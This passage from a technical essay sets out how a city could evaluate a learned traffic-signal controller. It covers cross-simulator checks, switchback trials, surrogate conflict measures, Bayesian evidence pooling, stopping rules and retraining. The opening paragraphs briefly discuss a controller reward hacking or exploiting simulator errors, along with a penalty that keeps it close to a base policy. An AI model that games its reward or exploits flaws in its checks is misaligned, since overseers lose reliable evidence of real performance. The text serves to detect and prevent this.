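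Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising a system for straying too far from the base policy. They compare how often each policy ends up in each situation and what it does there, because small differences in choices can add up to very different traffic. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacking while still allowing improvement over the base policy. A signal controller trained this way would lose reward for creating patterns of queues and greens that rarely occur under actuated control, and would probably reduce delay less than one trained without the penalty. The right strength of the penalty depends on how closely the proxy tracks the true objective under the base policy, and measuring that for conflicts and injuries requires the crash data that evaluators lack.

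Researchers can check for errors in the simulator by training a controller in one program and testing it in another. SUMO and VISSIM both let outside software read the traffic and set the lights, though someone has to build and calibrate the junction twice. If the controller cuts conflicts by 40% in SUMO and 35% in VISSIM, the benefit probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of either program. If it cuts them by 40% in one and 2% in the other, it may have exploited errors in the first simulator, or it may perform poorly in unfamiliar traffic, as the controller that Kwesiga and colleagues trained on a single traffic pattern did.

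Two simulators can also agree because they leave out the same things. Rear-end events made up most of the conflicts in all four of the Federal Highway Administration's simulators, and each assumes attentive drivers by default. A tougher test would add driver and pedestrian mistakes, as Du and colleagues did, but of several kinds, including late braking, red-light running and pedestrians crossing against the signal. Nobody knows how often each mistake happens at a given junction, so researchers would need to try a wide range of rates. Causing fewer collisions than actuated control across that whole range is a much harder test for a controller than lowering its own penalty. If a controller does better only when late braking is rare, engineers would know to check how often drivers brake late on the street.

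## Designing a field evaluation from several imperfect sources

A controller that does well in simulation still has to be tested with real drivers. Suppose a city wants to try one at 12 junctions that each have six police-recorded injury crashes a year, about the Texas average. A total of 72 crashes a year is too few to give a quick answer. The city therefore has to combine crash records with faster sources and allow for the errors in each.

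### The claim and the harm margin

The city decides to test the claim that the current version of the learned controller causes less than 8% more injury crashes than actuated control would cause in the same traffic (R below 1.08 in the earlier notation). An 8% increase would mean nearly six extra injury crashes a year.

The 8% margin is roughly the increase in crashes that would cancel the savings from better traffic flow. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that adaptive signals return $65.56 per dollar spent if they cut crashes by 13.3%, as in its Virginia data, and $25.46 if they don't affect safety. Each percentage point of crashes is therefore worth about $3 per dollar spent, so an increase of a little over 8% would cancel the $25.46. This assumes that crash costs rise in proportion to crashes and that the city resembles the places in the study. A city could reasonably choose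 a smaller margin, because a controller that increased crashes by the full 8% would have almost no overall benefit. But halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of crashes needed to test it. Even at 8%, the earlier formula gives about 37 years under each controller if the city relies on injury crashes alone.

Before the trial, the city also writes down what it will count:

- rear-end conflicts with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds and a following vehicle above 10 mph
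- crossing and left-turn conflicts with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 1.5 seconds
- pedestrian conflicts with a PET below 2 seconds, along with the vehicle's speed
- through and left-turning vehicles that enter on red

The main result is the total number of conflicts, with each type weighted by its estimated chance of causing an injury crash. Pedestrian conflicts have a separate limit, so a fall in rear-end conflicts can't hide a rise in danger to pedestrians. The city will also publish the whole TTC and PET curves so readers can check whether the result depends on the thresholds. If the developers trained the controller on one of these measures, the city needs a different one for its main test.

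### Alternating the two controllers

In a switchback trial, the experimenter repeatedly picks one of two treatments at random for the same unit and measures the result each time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) reports that ride-hailing companies test prices this way. They treat a whole city as one unit because a price offered to some drivers changes what the others do. Neighbouring signals also affect each other, so junctions that share traffic should switch together.

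The city divides 24 weeks into 12 pairs and tosses a coin to decide which week of each pair gets the learned controller. The random order allows a simple significance test. If the controllers were equally safe, the weekly results would be much the same under any other sequence of tosses. The analyst therefore recalculates the difference between controllers for all 4,096 possible sequences and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. With five pairs there are only 32 sequences, and at least two of them (6%) always give a difference that large, so the trial needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% level.

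Two published field trials of traffic signals changed the control method only once, so a change in the weather between the two periods could look like an effect of the signals. *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) describes a test at 23 Pittsburgh junctions during the evening rush hour. The existing software ran for three weekdays, and a new version ran for three weekdays the following week. Queues were 15% shorter with the new version, but the trial didn't measure safety. FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* describes a trial that used adaptive control from 4 to 15 November and coordinated control from 16 to 21 November.

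The main weakness of switching back and forth between controllers is carry-over, when one treatment still affects results after the next has begun. The city can avoid carrying over queues by switching at 3 am, but drivers' habits last longer. Someone who meets unexpected yellows one week may still drive cautiously the next, which makes the two controllers look more alike. That bias favours the new controller in a trial meant to show that it isn't much worse than the old one.

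Discarding the first day after each switch reduces carry-over, but *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that this can introduce another bias if the treatment has a different effect during the discarded time. For example, if the city always switched on Mondays, it would never measure Monday traffic. Varying the day of the switch can avoid this. Longer blocks also reduce carry-over but leave fewer blocks to compare, a tradeoff that *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes for computer networks. Switching daily would give 84 pairs in 24 weeks, but drivers would have no time to get used to either controller.

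Even weekly switching can't show what happens once drivers have adapted. FHWA's *Evaluation Methods and Techniques* (2024) warns that drivers in on–off trials may become unusually cautious and allow extra travel time, whereas they might settle into a stable pattern several weeks after a permanent change. The city should therefore follow the switchback trial with a long period of continuous operation and compare the results with those at similar junctions that keep the old controller. The National Academies' 2026 study of signal monitoring left 6 to 12 months between its before and after periods to keep novelty effects out of the crash data.

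The evaluation also has to compare the controllers at equal traffic volume. Suppose both produce 4 conflicts in a quiet hour and 20 in a busy one. If half the filmed hours are busy under the old controller and 60% under the new one, the averages are 12 and 13.6 conflicts per hour, and the new controller seems to cause 13% more conflicts. Comparing busy hours with busy hours removes the difference. The city should classify hours by the traffic arriving well upstream, because the controller affects queue lengths and how many vehicles get through the junction.

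### Sources that fail in different ways

| Source | What it adds | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video conflicts | Type and severity, within weeks | Tracking errors can change with queue length |
| Red-light running | A warning about right-angle crashes | Detectors may count legal right turns |
| Hard braking from connected vehicles | Large numbers, including upstream of the cameras | Only some vehicles report, and the mix changes |
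| Insurance claims | Damage-only crashes | Vague locations, missing small claims |
| Ambulance and hospital records | Injured people missing from police files | Matching errors, slow access |
| Police injury crashes | The outcome in the claim | Small numbers, changes in reporting |

These errors can have the same cause. Shorter queues reduce both false conflicts in the video and hard braking near the stop line, so a fall in both is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems.

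Signal controllers can log vehicles entering on red at little cost, but the logs need checking. In the National Academies' study of signal monitoring, which included 42 junctions, approaches where a larger share of traffic entered on red seemed to have fewer crashes. The researchers attributed this partly to detectors that couldn't reliably exclude drivers turning right on red. The result for entries on yellow was more believable. At a given traffic volume, crash risk was higher where a larger share of vehicles entered on yellow.

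Some agencies already act on such data. A Florida Department of Transportation system uses controller logs of conflicts and red-light running to recommend changes, including new yellow and red clearance times. A city with a similar system should keep those times fixed during the trial.

### How well hard braking predicts crashes

Connected vehicles report very large numbers of hard-braking events. Sakhare, Desai and colleagues (2025) used about 100 billion vehicle records to look for trouble spots on Indiana's roads in *Connected vehicle trajectory data to screen network for hard-braking and hard-acceleration events*. In the data that Li and colleagues collected through Android Auto, 18 times as many road segments had hard braking as had reported crashes. A clearly dangerous Californian freeway merge, with more than 80 crashes in ten years, had over 70 times the state's average freeway rate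 of hard braking.

There is less evidence for signalised junctions. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight such junctions. Hard braking correlated strongly with these crashes when it occurred more than 400 feet before the stop line. This finding is a useful clue about where to measure, because drivers braking that far upstream may have been surprised by the back of a queue. But eight junctions are too few for a precise estimate, and Li and colleagues' results differed widely between states.

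Hard-braking data are attractive for a switchback trial because they accumulate quickly. Li and colleagues recorded about one hard-braking event per 33 vehicle-miles on arterial roads. If each of the 12 junctions has 30,000 vehicles a day, 2% of those vehicles report data and the city measures half a mile of each trip, the city would record about 108 events a day in total. By the earlier formula, detecting a 20% reduction would take at least about four days under each controller, and detecting a 5% reduction would take at least about two months under each.

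The city should keep the same data provider and definition throughout. A memo hosted by StreetLight Data describes over 1.8 million braking and acceleration records from one week in November 2025, with braking ranging from 0.30 to 2.14 g. Ordinary tyres can't brake a car at 2.14 g, so some of those records must be impacts or sensor errors.

### From conflicts to a probability about crashes

Suppose the weighted conflict total in the switchback trial is 20% lower under the learned controller, with a 95% interval from 10% to 29% lower. The city then has to decide how much it can infer about crashes from that result.

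*Estimating Effectiveness of Safety Treatments in the Absence of Crash Data* (National Academies, 2023) includes an example of how uncertain it is to convert conflict reductions into crash reductions. Bellevue, Washington, gave pedestrians a head start over turning traffic on crossings at 20 junctions. Rear-end conflicts fell by 31% relative to comparison crossings. Two published models convert that into 11% and 24% fewer crashes. A crash study of the same treatment in three other cities had found 13% fewer crashes. When the researchers counted only the most extreme conflicts, the reduction was between 9% and 17%, depending on the cut-off, and was never statistically significant.

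The estimated 31% reduction in rear-end conflicts is doubtful. These conflicts fell slightly in the treated group, from 809 to 772, but rose from 5,256 to 7,221 in the comparison group. At three of the junctions, the cameras ran 40% longer after the change. The calculation used raw counts, so the estimate may partly reflect how the extra recording hours were split between the groups.

Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of what is plausible before the trial, and updates it with each new piece of evidence. It is easiest to work with ln R, which is zero if the controller has no effect. Each source provides an estimate and a standard deviation (SD), and

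combined ln R = sum of (estimate / SD²) / sum of (1 / SD²)

The prior here has a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.15, so R is probably between 0.75 and 1.34. That range roughly covers the results of crash studies of adaptive signals. It also covers the changes in crashes, from −20% to +34%, that the National Academies reported for six streets where engineers began adjusting signals using monitoring data.

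For the conflict result, the city assumes that crashes change with the square root of conflicts, so 20% fewer conflicts means about 11% fewer crashes, or an ln R of −0.112. The random error in the conflict result contributes an SD of 0.03 and doubt about the square root contributes 0.04. Much the largest part, 0.15, is for the possibility that the crash-to-conflict ratio differs between the controllers. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.16. The update is then

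combined ln R = (0 / 0.15² − 0.112 / 0.16²) / (1 / 0.15² + 1 / 0.16²) = −0.052

which makes R about 0.95. The table adds invented crash counts from continuous operation. The expected counts come from three earlier years of records, and the calculation allows for chance in both periods.

| Evidence | R (95% interval) | Chance that R is below 1.08 | Chance that R is below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
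| Prior only | 1.00 (0.75–1.34) | 70% | 50% |
| Prior and conflicts, no discount | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prior and conflicts, discounted | 0.95 (0.77–1.18) | 88% | 68% |
| After one year: 75 injury crashes, 72 expected | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) | 86% | 57% |
| After three years: 205 injury crashes, 216 expected | 0.95 (0.82–1.09) | 96% | 76% |

If the city required a 95% probability, the controller would pass after three years, but the city still couldn't claim that it was safer than the old one. Taking the conflict result at face value would have settled both questions after 24 weeks, but it would have relied on an untested assumption.

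The size of the discount matters a lot at first. Before any crash data arrive, the chance that R is below 1.08 would be 99% if the SD for the crash-to-conflict ratio were 0.05, and 77% if it were 0.30. After three years the crash counts carry more weight, but the larger SD would still lower the final figure from 96% to 93%, and leaving out the conflict trial would lower it to 92%. The pass therefore depends on the choice of SD, so the city should set it before the trial and publish the alternatives.

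Adding hard braking as another independent estimate would be a mistake, because it shares time-to-collision's main uncertainty: whether fewer alarming events mean fewer crashes. Treating the two measures as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

### If police reporting changes

The calculation so far assumes that police record the same share of injury crashes before and after the switch. The next table keeps the share before the switch at 68% and shows how the three-year result changes with the share recorded afterwards.

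| Reporting rate after the switch | Corrected crash ratio | Chance that R is below 1.08 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72% | 0.90 | 99% |
| 68% | 0.95 | 96% |
| 65% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 62% | 1.04 | 86% |
| 58% | 1.11 | 71% |

The controller would fail the 95% test if the reporting rate dropped by just over one percentage point. A fall of 8%, like the unexplained one in Staten Island's injury records, would be more than enough to make it fail.

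Linking hospital records to police reports can measure a change in the reporting rate, but 12 junctions have too few crashes for a precise estimate. To estimate the ratio of the two periods' reporting rates to within 5%, the city would need about 1,450 patients in each period, and these junctions have only around 106 injury crashes a year, including unrecorded ones. It would have to use patients from the whole city, which could hide a change that happens only where the learned controller runs.

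### Staged rollout and stopping rules

The city can begin by running the learned controller in shadow mode, where it receives live detector data and logs its choices while actuated control runs the lights. The logs would show how often the controller would switch the signals and whether it ever selects a change the rules forbid, but not how drivers would react. The controller could then run two junctions outside rush hour while an engineer watches, before the switchback trial starts at all 12. The city would extend it to other junctions only after a period of continuous operation.

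Other projects also begin with tests away from traffic. UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* describes a $5.7 million federal contract for roadside sensors that predict crashes, issue warnings and, in emergencies, adjust the signals. The researchers will test the sensors on a closed course in Northern California before moving to real junctions, and they aim to reduce collisions by 10% to 25%.

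Some events, such as a conflict monitor trip or a pedestrian clearance time that is too short, should return the junctions to actuated control at once. A single injury crash can't be a trigger, because the 12 junctions would have six a month anyway. A rule that stops the trial after 14 injury crashes in a month has about a 4% chance of a false alarm over a year. If the controller doubled injury crashes, the rule would probably stop the trial within two or three months. If it raised them by 20%, the chance of stopping within a year would be only about 17%.

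The city therefore needs a stopping rule for conflicts too. Under the two models in the Bellevue example, an 8% increase in crashes corresponds to about 11% or 28% more conflicts. The cautious choice is to pause the trial if conflicts are up by 11% at a planned check. Checking every week and stopping at the first bad result would cause too many false alarms, so two or three planned checks are better. Good early results shouldn't end the trial, because drivers may not have adapted yet.

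### After retraining

Retraining the controller or changing its reward, detectors or permitted phases should trigger a new evaluation. Engineers can first run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and compare how often they switch, how long their red lights last and how many vehicles are close to the stop line when the signal turns yellow. If these measures differ noticeably, the city runs a shorter switchback trial between the two versions, with at least six pairs of weeks.

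Evidence from the earlier version still counts after retraining, but it carries less weight. If the city thinks retraining could plausibly shift ln R, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 96% in the three-year result drops to 85% for the new version. At this rate, an operator that retrains every six months would never reach 95% unless there was strong evidence that each version controlled traffic much like the last one. A city may decide that a weaker assurance is enough.

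### What official guidance asks for

US guidance asks for evaluation in general terms. FHWA's *HSIP Evaluation Guide* (2017) says that evaluation should be standard practice in state and local safety programmes. FHWA also requires cities that receive its advanced-technology grants to report benefits, including safety. Its 2024 advice on adaptive signals compares on–off trials with before-and-after studies and calls crash reports "critical" for assessing safety. The advice isn't binding, sets no harm margin and doesn't discuss controllers that retrain. The UK government's *TAG Unit E1 Evaluation* (2022) says that monitoring should be planned early enough to collect baseline data before a scheme starts.

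Vendors tend to use surrogate measures less cautiously than guidance advises. Porter, Kersavage and colleagues, who wrote the National Academies' guide to evaluating treatments without crash data, list frequently changing signal timings among the treatments suited to surrogate measures. But they also say that such measures can't be assumed to show even relative safety without an established link to crashes. Their *Implementation Memo for NCHRP Project 17-86 Research Findings and Products* describes the use of surrogate measures as still at an early stage and proposes a star rating for surrogate studies, like the existing one for crash studies.

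The newest American guidance, the National Academies' *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), gives agencies two methods for estimating how signal changes affect crashes. It covers changes that engineers make using monitoring data, so its factors for estimating crash effects may not apply to a learned controller. The report found mixed results on six streets and recommends that agencies keep monitoring both surrogates and crashes, which is close to the design described here.

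### Cost and privacy

The evaluation could cost more than the controller. MVRPC (2026), a regional planning body in Ohio, puts AI conflict analysis in its $100,000 to $500,000 cost band, alongside signal upgrades. That is hard to justify for a single junction, but a city testing 12 can share equipment between them, film a sample of hours and use the same cameras for both controllers. If better traffic flow returns $25 for each dollar spent, the city could also afford to check that the controller isn't causing injuries. Small towns could pool their trials if they use the same controller version and the same definitions.

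Privacy is a harder objection, because the evaluation involves filming people in the street, tracking vehicles and using medical records. Roadside software can extract paths from the video and delete the footage, but reviewers need some clips to check the software for errors. The city can keep a small random sample of clips, with faces and number plates blurred, and delete them on a fixed date. A hospital or health agency can link the records itself and give the evaluator only the number of matches.

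Li and colleagues used differential privacy for hard-braking data, which usually works by adding random noise to published totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one driver. The noise can obscure a daily count at one junction, so the city should ask for weekly totals across all 12 junctions throughout the trial. These totals would not show which junction had a problem, so the city would have to rely on video for that.
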